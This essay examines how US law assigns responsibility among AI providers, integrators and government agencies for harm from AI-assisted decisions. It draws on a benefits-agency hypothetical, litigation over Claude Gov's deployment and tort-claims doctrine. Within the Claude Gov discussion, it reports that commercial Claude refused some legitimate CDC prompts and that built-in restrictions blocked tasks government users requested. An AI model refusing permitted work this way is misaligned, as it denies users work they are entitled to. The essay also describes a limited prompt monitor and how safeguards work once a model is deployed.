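# Dividing responsibility between AI providers and government agencies for harm from AI-assisted decisions

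## Who controls what when an agency uses a company's AI model?

Government agencies now use artificial intelligence to help decide whose benefits to cut, whom to investigate and what to attack in war. Few build it themselves. A company trains the model and sets limits on how it behaves, and the agency decides where to use it and what to do with its output. If the resulting decision harms someone, the company and the agency can each blame the other.

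In the United States, who, if anyone, has to pay for harm from an AI-assisted decision depends mostly on rules older than the technology. Some rules cover when a person may sue the government, and others cover how far a government contractor shares the government's protection from lawsuits. Many of them depend on who controlled the thing that went wrong, so it helps to know first who controls an AI model once an agency has it.

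### From the provider to the official

The systems discussed here are mostly large language models, programs that learn patterns from enormous collections of text and then answer questions, summarize files or, with the right tools, carry out tasks. They make mistakes and sometimes behave in ways their makers did not intend. A *model provider* is the company that trains such a model and supplies it, directly or through others. Examples include Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI, Google and xAI. Defense One (2026), a military affairs publication, reported that all four won Pentagon contracts in July 2025 for their most advanced models.

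An agency often gets the model through another company. An *integrator* is a company that builds a provider's model into a product or system for an agency. It connects the model to the agency's databases, writes the standing instructions that the model receives with every request, and designs the screen that shows the answer. A cloud company usually runs the model on its computers and may resell access to it. The cloud arrangement can determine which model an agency gets. In early 2026 Claude was the only one of the four providers' models on the Pentagon's classified networks, and a defense official told Defense One that one key reason was how easily it ran on Amazon's cloud, which supplies the largest part of the Pentagon's computing contract. The *government deployer* ("the agency" for short) is the public agency that uses the system and acts on its output. An official inside the agency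 signs the decision.

In a hypothetical case, a federal benefits agency wants to find people it has overpaid. It hires an integrator, which builds a provider's model into a system that reads case files and flags likely overpayments. In one file, the model mistakes a yearly wage for a monthly one, and the system flags the recipient. An official approves the flag in under a minute. The payments stop, and the recipient can't pay the rent and loses their home.

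The provider in this example trained the model for general use and may never learn that the file exists. It could make its next model better at reading wage records, but it had no way to stop this decision. The integrator knew far more about the task. It chose the instructions and the data, and it decided whether the official would see the original pay record beside the flag or only the flag. The cloud company could have turned off the machines but had no reason to. The agency decided to use a model to look for overpayments, set the number of flags an official must clear in a day, and chose to stop payments before the recipient could object. Only the official had the flag, the file and the power to say no, but the official spent less than a minute reviewing the flag and the file.

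Contracts can move almost any of these pieces from one party to another, and outsiders can seldom read the contracts or inspect the systems. One arrangement became public because the two sides went to court over it.

### Three layers of protection, and what remains of them after delivery

In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described in some detail how Claude reaches the military and what Anthropic can do once it is there. The suit arose from a disagreement over two limits on military use, and on August 27 the court ruled mostly for Anthropic. The two sides hardly disputed the facts about the technology, so those facts are useful whatever happens to the ruling.

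American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025, the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, has used Claude Gov through platforms that Anthropic's partners run. Claude Gov is a group of models for national security customers, and it has only some of commercial Claude's three layers of protection.

Anthropic first shapes the model through training, using techniques called "alignment" to make it follow human values and intentions more reliably. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, gave examples in a parallel case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). It said Anthropic has disabled Claude from certain tasks, such as making biological or nuclear weapons, and trains it to follow a written "constitution" of general principles, which include balancing helpfulness against avoiding harm.

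Runtime safeguards are software that runs while people use the model. On the commercial version, they can detect activity that Anthropic considers harmful as it happens, and they can sometimes intervene.

The last layer is the *usage policy*, the contract terms in which a provider lists forbidden uses of its model. Anthropic's customers agree to avoid what the company calls "applications for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready".

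People call all of these *safeguards*, meaning any measure that limits harmful model behavior or use. Using one word for them makes it easy to miss how differently they are affected when the model runs on someone else's computers.

Claude Gov keeps the behavior it learned in training, including its refusals, when it runs on the government's network. Anthropic has no part in running it there.

Very little of the runtime layer remains when a government agency uses the model. According to the Northern District of California, Claude Gov has a limited monitor that records risk scores for users' prompts, but the monitor cannot block anything or change how the model behaves, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

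By January 2026, the department's platform partners had accepted a version of Anthropic's usage policy with fewer restrictions than the commercial one. It permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, for example, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The court found that these limits were purely contractual, because Anthropic cannot technically enforce them or directly see how the department uses the model.

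A provider that cannot see how its model is used may have to ask the integrator, as one episode suggests. According to BGR's *Anthropic Rejected The Pentagon's Surveillance Push*, an Anthropic employee asked a senior executive at Palantir, a large integrator of military software, what part their platform had played in the American operation against Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela. Pentagon leaders reportedly took offense. The court's account of what appears to be the same exchange also has Anthropic questioning the integrator, but it names neither the person nor the software company. It notes that the government's file does not show whether the remark concerned the model's abilities, the legality of the operation or something else. Anthropic did not try to stop the use, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that the company had no objection.

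The Pentagon also lacked complete information about its own use of Anthropic's tools. Defense One reported that the department was asking its commands how much they used the tools.

The model does not change after delivery. Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down, and cannot read the department's prompts. To update Claude, the company has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one, because it cannot patch Claude the way a software firm patches a program. Before a replacement goes into operational use, outside cloud companies and the department run their own security tests and evaluations. They give the model prompts that imitate real work, then compare its behavior with earlier baselines and with human answers. Anthropic neither conducts nor supervises these tests, but it responds to the department's feedback and requests.

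Much of this comes from a written declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, who is not a neutral witness. But the government had strong reason to contradict Ramasamy and did not. On March 17, 2026, Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, declared that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter the department's Claude or even shut it off, before or during a military operation. Michael's next declaration, a week later, omitted that claim and mentioned only risks in model updates. The government even relied on Ramasamy's description of the testing for its own argument. The evidence on remote control is therefore about as good as a lawsuit between the two parties could make it. But it covers only one provider and one department, and other government systems may work differently.

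### What the agency cannot see

The government's remaining worry was that a provider could train something unwanted into the next version of a model before handing it over, and the agency might not notice. According to Courthouse News, the Pentagon's position was that Anthropic could encode restrictions, even on lawful uses, that the department would be unable to monitor.

An agency cannot fully know how a language model will behave, because the model is a "black box" in the sense that nobody can read its code and list everything it will refuse or get wrong. Testers learn only how it behaves on the prompts they try. The Northern District of California did not deny this, but pointed out that many defense software vendors could slip unwanted functions into an update, and that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model.

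The D.C. Circuit gave the point more weight. On September 25, it voted two to one, under a different statute, to uphold the department's exclusion of Claude, partly because restrictions built into the model had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree to do so.

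The two courts disagreed about what the law allowed the government to do, but their descriptions of the technology were largely compatible. A provider can have shaped every answer a model gives even if it loses all access to the model after delivery.

The best-documented refusals happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, where the general commercial Claude refused some of the agency's prompts. A disease laboratory has ordinary reasons to ask questions that would look sinister coming from a member of the public. The CDC could not simply overrule the model. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the CDC's mission, and nothing in the court file suggests that the CDC was unhappy with the outcome.

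The provider controls training but only partly controls the other safeguards once it has delivered the model, so the common claim that "the vendor controls the safeguards" is only partly true. The table shows this division. Its middle column assumes that the provider runs the model on computers it controls, and its right-hand column is based on the court's findings about Claude Gov.

| Safeguard | Hosted commercial model | Model running inside a government system |
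|---|---|---|
| Training | Provider | Provider, up to delivery; the trained behavior then stays fixed |
| Blocking harmful activity as it happens | Provider | Not the provider; its monitor has no power to intervene |
| Monitoring of prompts | Provider | Government side; the monitor records risk scores that the provider cannot see |
| Terms of the usage policy | Provider, subject to negotiation | Provider, subject to negotiation |
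| Enforcement of the usage policy | Provider, through detection and by closing accounts | Provider, through the contract alone and without a direct view of use |
| Testing a new version before use | Provider, and the agency if it chooses | Cloud companies and the agency |
| Replacing the model | Provider | Provider trains the replacement; the agency approves it for use |
| Switching the model off | Provider or agency | Government side; the provider cannot |
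| Checking an output before acting on it | Agency | Agency |

The bottom row matters most to the benefits recipient. A civilian agency might well use a hosted model, as the CDC did, and the provider's runtime safeguards would then be fully in effect. They probably would not have prevented the mistake, because they are designed to detect harmful activity and reading a pay record is ordinary office work. The usage policy would not have prevented it either, unless it forbade this kind of task. Better training might have made the error rarer. But the checks most likely to catch it were a trial on the agency's own wage records, which the integrator or the agency could have run, and an official opening the file.

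### The words the law uses

The recipient will want a court to make somebody pay, and a few legal terms govern whether that can happen.

A *tort* is a wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue. *Damages* are the money a court orders the wrongdoer to pay, which here might cover the missed benefits and the cost of losing the home.

*Negligence* is liability for failing to take reasonable care, so the recipient would have to show, for example, that the integrator should have tested the system on wage records or that the official should have looked at the file. *Strict liability* applies whether or not the defendant took care, so the recipient would not have to prove what a careful AI company does.

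*Immunity* protects a defendant from a suit even if it did wrong. The federal government has a broad form called *sovereign immunity*, which bars suits for damages unless the government has consented to them.

*Indemnity* is one party's promise to cover another's losses or legal liabilities. Depending on their contract, a company that loses in court may be able to recover the money from the agency, or the agency from the company. *Preemption* means that federal law displaces conflicting state law. Most American injury law is state law, so a supplier that can show a conflict may defeat the recipient's claim without having to argue that its product was safe.

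## Why is responsibility hard to place when many people contribute?

In the benefits example, the provider's engineers, a designer at the integrator, the manager who set the daily quota of flags and the official who approved the recipient's flag all played a small part in the recipient losing their home. None of them intended this, and each can point to someone else whose part looks bigger. This is the *many-hands problem*, the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for an outcome that many people contributed to.

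### Blaming the top, or blaming everyone

The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) argued in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* that so many officials contribute to a decision in a modern state, in so many ways, that it is hard to say which of them is morally responsible. He thought that both of the usual answers to this problem distorted the idea of responsibility.

One answer is to blame whoever is at the top. In the example, that is the head of the agency, who may know nothing about how the system reads wages. A leader who publicly "takes responsibility" also usually suffers little, and the announcement often ends the search for the people who made the mistakes, as Thompson (2014) observed in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*.

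The other answer is to blame the whole organization. Then either every member is equally guilty or every member is excused, and an employee who warned against the quota is judged the same as the manager who set it. Thompson did not object to fining organizations or making them pay, only to stopping there, because individuals still have to carry out any reform, and they have less reason to be careful if nobody asks what they did.

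In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) preferred to assess each person's responsibility individually. People are morally responsible for an outcome if something they did, or failed to do, was one of its causes, and if they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. The causal condition is easy to meet. The engineers, the designer, the manager and the official probably all meet it, since changing any one of their contributions might have prevented the recipient from losing payments. Deciding who is responsible therefore depends mostly on whether ignorance or compulsion excuses them, and Thompson was strict about accepting either excuse.

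Ignorance is no excuse if it is deliberate or negligent. An executive can be responsible without having foreseen the particular mistake, if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. Officials who say they were forced to act usually mean that they disliked their other options. Aristotle gives the example of a sea captain who must throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship. The captain still chooses, but any blame has to take account of how bad the alternative was.

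### What computers add

The officials Thompson wrote about worked for the same government, but software brings in outside companies. In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability that come with software. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, revisits them for machine learning.

The first barrier to placing responsibility is the problem of many hands. No single person at a software company makes every development decision, and the product usually depends on other companies' software too. Machine learning makes responsibility even harder to place, because whoever builds a model into a product adds it as a single component, although many people contributed to the model.

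Nissenbaum called the second barrier "bugs". Developers describe errors as an unavoidable part of software, which makes it seem that no one is at fault. The excuse is more believable for machine learning, since everyone expects a model to get some cases wrong. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer detector that is right 94 percent of the time, whose makers can dismiss any particular mistake as one of the expected 6 percent. A benefits agency could do the same. But if it flags 10,000 people for owing money and 6 percent of the flags are wrong, it should expect to accuse 600 people wrongly. Even though nobody can predict which people those will be, someone either accepted that number of errors or never asked what it was.

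The third barrier is blaming the computer, which Nissenbaum compared to blaming the bullet in a shooting. An agency does this in a small way when it writes to a recipient that "the system identified an overpayment." The fourth is ownership without liability, in which companies claim strong property rights in their software but use license terms to disclaim responsibility for what it does. Cooper and colleagues add that some vendors cite trade secrets to keep independent auditors out. The integrator could give the same reason for refusing to tell a recipient's lawyer how often its system misreads wages.

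### Two excuses that fit together

When an agency stops a recipient's payments because an AI model misread a pay record, the provider can say that it did not make the decision, and the agency can say that it could not have known the model would make that error. If they are both right, no single party understood the model and also made the decision, so the recipient has nobody to blame.

By Thompson's standard, the agency's excuse is weak. Anyone who buys a language model should know that it will misread some documents, and the agency could have tested this one first. The provider has a better excuse, at least for a file it never saw. That excuse would be much weaker if the provider had known that its model confused pay periods and kept quiet, or had advertised the model for checking benefits.

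Some of the ignorance is real, though. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, use the term *accountability horizon* for the point beyond which a company or agency cannot see the others involved. The company or agency generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom they deal with in turn, but little beyond that. Providers may not know what customers do with a model, while customers typically lack access to the model and often to information about how it was trained and tested. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases nobody knows enough about both how a system was made and how it is used to assess its risks reliably. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) still describes the evidence about which organizations supply which others as relatively underdeveloped.

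According to *Position is Power* (2025), each organization in the chain can add standing instructions that significantly change the model's behavior, but can see only its own.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives several reasons why users may never learn of a risk. A supplier may keep it confidential or may not know that it has created one. The risk may also arise only when different companies' technologies are combined. Suppose the agency's database stores the amount of a wage and the pay period in separate fields, and the integrator's software passes on only the amount. The model receives only "31,000" and treats it as monthly pay. The provider's tests would not reveal this problem, because its test documents state the pay period, and the agency's records are correct. The fault is in the connection between the database and the model, which the integrator built and which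 the provider and the agency may never have examined.

This makes the agency's ignorance easier to understand but doesn't excuse it. A trial on a few hundred real files would probably have exposed the missing field, even if nobody knew how the model worked. The same paper proposes dividing responsibility according to what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented, and the last criterion counts against both the integrator and the agency.

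Cobbe and colleagues are more critical of providers. They argue that large providers use take-it-or-leave-it contracts to keep control of their services, including the right to change or withdraw them, while disclaiming liability for what happens when customers use them. This concern is reasonable when a model runs on the provider's own computers, as a civilian agency's might, because a provider that can monitor the model and intervene has a weaker claim to ignorance. It applies much less to Claude Gov, because Anthropic can no longer monitor or control the model once the government has it.

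### Did the official really decide?

The companies and the agency's managers can also point to the official who approved the flag.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) explains why blaming the person closest to a failure can be unfair. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, the nearest human takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation. In 1979, for example, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water, so the operators relied on a misleading reading from another tank and shut off pumps that would have helped. Less than two weeks later, a front-page *Los Angeles Times* headline blamed the accident mainly on human error.

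Pilots can end up in the same position. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447, the autopilot disconnected, and the plane hit the Atlantic four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. The pilots did make mistakes, and American news coverage concentrated on them, although Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had started replacing the sensors. Elish points out that the certification rules treat an autopilot as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can have failed.

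Elish picked these cases to illustrate an idea about public blame, so they can't show how often such blame occurs or what a court would do. In Elish's counterexample, the manufacturer was blamed after its radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The technicians operating the machine could not see the malfunction, and investigators had months to look into it before the story became public. The benefits official is closer to the pilots than to those technicians, because the official could have opened the pay record.

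The quota determines whether the official could realistically open the file. If the agency expects 600 flags in an eight-hour day, the official has 48 seconds for each. If opening and reading a file takes five minutes, an official who checked every one would get through only 96 that day. Like Aristotle's captain, the official had a choice, but the manager who set the quota had already largely determined it.

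Many governments nevertheless rely on this kind of approval. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) sorts 41 policy documents from around the world by the role they require humans to play: 23 enacted or proposed laws, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about controversial American risk assessments used in criminal justice and child welfare. The European Union's data protection law, for example, restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Washington State lets agencies use facial recognition in some cases only if high-impact decisions get "meaningful human review". An agency could cite the 48-second approval as proof that it had followed either rule, although it would struggle to show that the review was "meaningful".

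Green then compared the oversight the policies require with research on how people work with algorithms. The vast majority of that research suggested that people cannot reliably provide this oversight, and a common worry was that they rely too much on the algorithm's advice. Green concluded that the policies fail to help and also do harm, because they make agencies feel safe about adopting faulty systems and let vendors and agencies blame low-level staff.

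The survey is strong evidence that lawmakers made an assumption without checking it, but weaker evidence about the benefits official. Green gathered the 41 documents by searching laws, news and academic work, so they are not a representative sample, and the survey predates government use of today's language models. The official can also check a wage by opening the file, whereas a judge looking at a score for the risk of future crime cannot check it that day because the future has not happened. With enough time, officials might catch far more of these errors than Green's conclusion suggests, though they might catch fewer if the model gives a fluent explanation of its mistake.

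Research on pilots gives some reason for pessimism about human oversight. Elish cites studies finding that pilots' awareness generally falls as automation increases, and that their skills fade when a machine takes over. An official who has spent two years approving flags may likewise no longer be good at reading pay records. Speed could make oversight even harder. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) doubts that monitoring will work well for AI systems that act on their own at superhuman speed and scale.

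An agency could test whether an official's approval is a real decision by slipping flags it knows to be wrong into the official's queue and counting how many the official rejects. Rejecting nearly all of them would show that it is, but if the official rejects almost none, the agency has in effect let the model decide and should answer for it on that basis. Under a similar proposal from Green, an agency would have to justify an algorithm in writing before adopting it for important decisions, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and then get public review and approval.

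### Blame, liability and the duty to explain

"Who is responsible?" can mean who is morally to blame, who is legally liable to compensate the victim, or who owes the victim and the public an explanation. Moral blame depends on what people did and whether they have an excuse.

The duty to explain is the least familiar of these. In the account Cooper and colleagues take from the political scientist Mark Bovens, someone has to explain and justify their conduct to a *forum*, such as a court or an oversight committee, which can question them, judge the answers and perhaps impose a penalty. This person need not be the one who did wrong. A forum may choose them because of their position or because they can explain what happened.

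In the benefits case, blame, liability and the ability to explain the error could easily fall to different parties. The manager who set the quota may deserve the most blame. A court might order the integrator to pay, or sovereign immunity might leave the recipient without compensation. The integrator may also be the only party that can explain why the pay period went missing. Even when blame and liability fall on the same people, they need not match in size. Thompson (2004) noted in *The Problem of Many Hands* that one official can be more at fault than another without owing a proportionately larger share of the compensation.

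A recipient who gets only one of these may have good reason to be dissatisfied. A settlement could replace the lost money while the quota remains and the software keeps dropping the pay period. A public hearing could expose both problems while the recipient still has no home.

### Sharing responsibility without diluting it

A person's blame for a harm does not shrink merely because others contributed to it, so having ten contributors does not leave each with a tenth. If the integrator's software dropped the pay period, the manager's quota is no more reasonable than it was before. One person's conduct can reduce another's blame only by changing what the other could have known or done. If the integrator also hid the pay record from the official, for example, the official has a much better excuse. Damages are somewhat more like a fixed amount to be divided, because the recipient lost a certain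 sum and the more one party pays, the less is left for the others.

People in organizations often excuse what they did by saying that someone else would have done it otherwise. This is often true, because an organization can usually replace one employee with another. But Thompson argued that if this excuses the first person, it also excuses the replacement, and so on until nobody is responsible for something that people plainly did. Thompson therefore counts an action as a cause if it would have been necessary had nobody else done enough to bring about the result. If two officials each approve the flag when one approval is enough, neither can avoid responsibility by pointing to the other.

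Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, argue that philosophers have been "too quick" to conclude that individual responsibility falls short when people act together. They present this partly as a reply to Thompson, though Thompson also thought that individuals could be held responsible more often than people assume. It helps to be specific about what each person is responsible for. We can probably name one person who decided not to test the system on the agency's own wage records, even though we can't reasonably name one person who caused the recipient to lose their home.

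Thompson conceded that after a large disaster, the harm may be greater than all the individual faults added together. Thompson proposed appointing people in advance to watch for flaws in how an organization works, and holding them accountable if they fail to fix or report those flaws. A benefits agency could make one person responsible for the trial on real files and another for the quota. Thompson admitted it was ironic to solve the many-hands problem by involving more people.

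## When can an injured person sue the government?

The benefits recipient would most obviously sue the agency that stopped the payments, but sovereign immunity protects the agency unless Congress has consented to the suit. American courts took this rule from English law, under which subjects needed the king's permission to sue him. The Institute for Justice, a nonprofit law firm that often sues governments, says in its explainer *Federal Tort Claims Act* that before 1946, someone hurt by a federal employee could either sue the employee, who might have little money, or ask Congress for a "private bill", a law that compensated only them.

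### What Congress agreed to

The *Federal Tort Claims Act* (FTCA) of 1946 replaced most of those private bills. It makes the government liable for harm that its employees negligently or wrongfully cause at work, if a private person would be liable under the law of the state where it happened. In findings printed with the Act in the U.S. Code, Congress later described this as an employer's ordinary responsibility for its employees' torts. The injured person must first send the agency a written claim within two years, and can sue if the agency denies the claim or takes more than six months to decide. A judge decides the case without a jury.

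The recipient has to show that a federal employee was careless, and the Act's definition of a federal agency excludes contractors. If the integrator's software dropped the pay period, that was the integrator's negligence, not the government's. Courts treat a contractor's staff as federal employees only if the government supervises their daily work in detail, which it would rarely do with a software company. The recipient would therefore have to base the claim on the carelessness of the official who approved the flag without opening the file, or of the managers who set the quota and never tested the system.

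The injured person must also show negligence, because the Act does not allow strict liability. In *Laird v. Nelms* (1972), a North Carolina couple said that a sonic boom from military planes had damaged their property. They could not prove negligence, so they argued that supersonic flight was dangerous enough that the government should pay anyway. The Supreme Court rejected that argument. A recipient harmed by an AI's mistake would therefore get no compensation under the Act if the agency had been reasonably careful.

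The recipient must also show that a private person would be liable for similar conduct. No private person runs a federal benefits program, but courts accept a rough match, so the recipient could point to an insurance company that carelessly cuts off a customer. That comparison may still fail, because many states do not allow negligence suits over purely financial losses and treat a withheld payment as a matter of contract. If the payments were Social Security, the recipient would probably lose at once, since a separate statute bars FTCA suits on claims that arise under the Social Security Act and requires people to use the agency's own appeals.

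A recipient who gets this far still faces the Act's exceptions, which include claims arising from wartime combat and from misrepresentation, including careless false statements. In *United States v. Neustadt* (1961), the misrepresentation exception barred a claim by home buyers who had overpaid because they trusted a faulty government appraisal. It would probably also bar a claim by someone who never applied for benefits because an agency's chatbot wrongly told them they did not qualify. The recipient in the example has a better chance, because the harm came from the agency stopping the payments, not from the recipient believing something false.

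Even a recipient who wins gets only compensation, because the Act rules out punitive damages, which are extra money meant to punish. An agency that ignored repeated warnings about its system would therefore owe no more than one that received none.

### Was it a decision about policy?

The exception most likely to defeat the recipient's claim covers *discretionary functions*, roughly the decisions in which officials exercise judgment about public policy. It applies even if they exercised that judgment badly. Courts ask first whether the employee had a choice, and then whether that kind of choice involves policy.

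The test for the discretionary function exception comes from *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988). In 1979, two-month-old Kevan Berkovitz swallowed a dose of oral polio vaccine, caught polio and became almost completely paralyzed. His family alleged, among other things, that federal regulators had licensed the vaccine without first receiving the required test data. Justice Marshall wrote for a unanimous Supreme Court that the exception could not cover this, because the regulators had no discretion to skip a mandatory step. The family may also have meant that the regulators had checked the vaccine against the safety standards and wrongly concluded that it met them. Marshall wrote that whether the exception covered that claim depended on whether the officials were applying objective scientific standards or making policy judgments, which a lower court would have to determine.

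Three years later the Court made the policy step much easier for the government. Thomas Gaubert, a shareholder in a failed savings and loan association, blamed federal regulators who had become involved in its daily business. In *U.S. v. Gaubert*, Justice White (1991) held that the exception can cover day-to-day management as well as high-level planning. If a rule gives an official discretion, courts must presume that the official used it for policy reasons. They consider whether the decision is "susceptible to policy analysis", not what the official was thinking.

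The agency's decision to buy the model almost certainly falls within the exception. The agency was free to choose another model, and comparing models on price, accuracy and security is a policy judgment.

Setting the error threshold is probably covered too. Suppose the system gives each case a score from 0 to 100, and the agency chooses the score above which it flags a case. With a threshold of 90, it might wrongly accuse 100 people and miss $20 million in overpayments. With a threshold of 60, it might wrongly accuse 1,000 people and miss $5 million. Whether catching another $15 million in overpayments justifies 900 more false accusations is a policy question. The government could similarly defend the official's quota by citing *Varig Airlines* (1984), in which the Supreme Court held that the exception covered the decision to spot-check aircraft designs instead of inspecting everything. The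 aviation agency had to balance safety against limited resources, and a benefits agency with a backlog faces a similar tradeoff.

Under *Gaubert*, the exception might apply even if the threshold was the integrator's default setting and nobody at the agency had thought about it. In *Immunity for Imaginary Policy in Tort Claims Against the Federal Government* (2025), the law professor Gregory Sisk argues that lower courts regularly excuse ordinary negligence by citing policy reasons that could have influenced a decision but did not.

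The recipient's best chance is to challenge the official's approval of the single flag. Whether a wage is yearly or monthly has a right answer, and getting it wrong serves no policy. *Gaubert* gives the example of an official who drives carelessly on government business. Driving takes constant judgment, but not about policy. The government would reply that the official had to decide how long to spend on each file, and that dividing limited time is a policy matter.

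Some courts have resisted that reply. In *Coulthurst v. United States* (2000), a prisoner was hurt when a cable on an exercise machine snapped. The federal appeals court in New York said the exception could cover a decision about how often to inspect the equipment, but not an inspector's laziness or inattention. A recipient relying on that case has reason to accuse the official of inattention and say as little as possible about the quota, even though the quota probably did more to cause the mistake. The law would then encourage the recipient to blame the person with the least control, much as Elish's concept of the moral crumple zone predicts.

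### The wrong house

The Supreme Court considered a closely related problem in *Martin v. United States* (2025). Officers looking for a suspected gang residence raided the wrong house, injuring innocent people and damaging their home. The agent in charge blamed an error in a personal GPS device, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Martin v. United States* (2025).

A lower court had ruled against the family partly because of the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which puts federal law above state law. The court thought the clause protected federal employees who were furthering federal policy and obeying federal law. All nine justices disagreed, as the Congressional Research Service's *Martin v. United States* (2025) explains. The FTCA is itself federal law and adopts state injury law as its standard, so the two cannot conflict.

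The government won a different point. Congress lets people sue over some intentional torts by federal law enforcement officers, such as false arrest. The lower court had assumed that the discretionary function exception never applies to those suits, but the justices held that it can, according to SCOTUSblog's *Martin v. United States* (2025). They sent the case back for the lower court to decide whether the exception covered this raid.

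The justices therefore left open whether an official who acts on a machine's wrong answer without checking it has made a policy choice. *Through Federal Accountability Looking Glass* (2025), an article in the libertarian Cato Institute's annual review of the Court, finds hints in the opinion that the justices want to make suits against the government easier, but those hints do not bind lower courts. If following a GPS device to the wrong door counts as a policy choice, approving an AI system's mistaken flag probably does too.

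### What a rule requiring human review would change

The exception does not apply if a binding rule leaves the official no choice, but the rule would have to be specific. Suppose a regulation required officials to compare each flagged wage with the original pay record before stopping payments. An official who skipped the comparison would have disobeyed a mandatory instruction, like the regulators in *Berkovitz*. If the regulation required only "meaningful human review", the agency could argue that officials had discretion to decide what was meaningful, and *Gaubert*'s presumption would help the government.

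Under a law Congress passed in 1988, agencies that compare computerized sets of records to check who qualifies for federal benefits generally may not cut anyone off until they have independently verified the result and given the person notice and a chance to contest it. This rule might well apply if the system in the example found overpayments by matching the agency's records against another agency's wage database, and it would be hard to call a 48-second approval independent verification. The rule might not apply if the model only read documents already in one case file.

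A weak rule could leave the recipient worse off than no rule. Under *Gaubert*, the exception also covers an employee who does exactly what a regulation requires. If a regulation required only that a human approve each flag, an official who clicked "approve" without reading anything would have complied, and the government could use the regulation as its defense.

### Suing the official personally

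Since 1988, federal employees have been immune from injury suits under state law over what they do in the course of their work. The United States takes the employee's place as defendant, and all the FTCA's exceptions apply. If one of them bars the claim, the injured person cannot sue the employee instead.

The recipient could try to sue the official for violating the Constitution, for example by taking away benefits without due process. In *Bivens* (1971), the Supreme Court allowed a man to seek damages from federal narcotics agents over an unconstitutional search, although no statute authorized the suit. The Court allowed two more kinds of case by 1980 and has refused every new kind since.

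One refusal, *Schweiker v. Chilicky* (1988), concerned almost the same harm as in the benefits example. Three people had lost their Social Security disability benefits during a government campaign to review who still qualified. They all eventually got their benefits back, but in the meantime they had gone without the money they lived on, and they sought damages from the officials in charge. The Court accepted that restoring the benefits did not fully make up for this, but it refused to allow damages because Congress had designed an elaborate appeals process and had chosen not to include compensation for hardship.

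*Egbert v. Boule* (2022) made new claims even harder to bring. An innkeeper near the Canadian border said that a Border Patrol agent had thrown him to the ground and prompted a tax audit after he complained. The Court said that judges should not create a damages remedy if there is any reason to think Congress might be better suited to decide, and there is almost always such a reason.

State and local officials are easier to sue because an 1871 statute, now known as *section 1983*, expressly allows damages suits against people who violate federal rights while using state authority. Their main defense is *qualified immunity*, which protects officials unless they violated a right that was already "clearly established". In practice, the injured person often needs an earlier court decision that condemned very similar conduct. The defense should therefore be stronger when officials use new technology,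 since few courts will have ruled on it.

A recent ruling in Kentucky went the other way. A detective in the city of Florence allegedly relied only on a facial recognition match to identify Alain Vizcay Osorio as a check fraud suspect. Osorio went to jail, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), a federal judge ruled in November 2026 that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The judge denied the detective qualified immunity at this stage of the case, and saw good reason to think that no warrant would have been issued if the detective had fully explained how he identified Osorio.

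Osorio has not yet won, and the detective denies wrongdoing. But the judge did not need a precedent about facial recognition, because the old rule that police need good evidence for an arrest was clear enough. Someone whose benefits stopped without notice might make a similar argument, since the right to notice is also much older than AI.

### Orders instead of damages

An injured person can more easily get a court to undo a federal decision than get damages for it. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a court can set aside an agency's decision if it is unlawful or "arbitrary and capricious", for example because the agency ignored an obvious problem or gave no sensible reason. The court can also make the agency decide again or order it to do something the law requires. Congress has waived sovereign immunity for these suits as long as the person is not asking for money damages.

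A court can sometimes also order the agency to pay money that a statute already entitled the person to, because that payment is not compensation for an injury. If the recipient's $1,000 monthly payments stopped for eight months, the recipient might get back $8,000 through such an order or through the program's own appeals, but neither would cover the cost of the eviction.

In May 2026, a federal court in New York overturned a large set of AI-assisted decisions. Staff from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, had selected National Endowment for the Humanities grants to terminate. According to Judge Colleen McMahon's opinion in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026), DOGE employee Justin Fox looked for more grants to cancel by giving ChatGPT a short description of each one and asking,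 "Does the following relate at all to DEI?", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. Fox did not define the term or know what definition ChatGPT applied. ChatGPT classified a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes as related to DEI. Neither Fox nor the colleague he worked with read the grant applications. The government terminated more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million.

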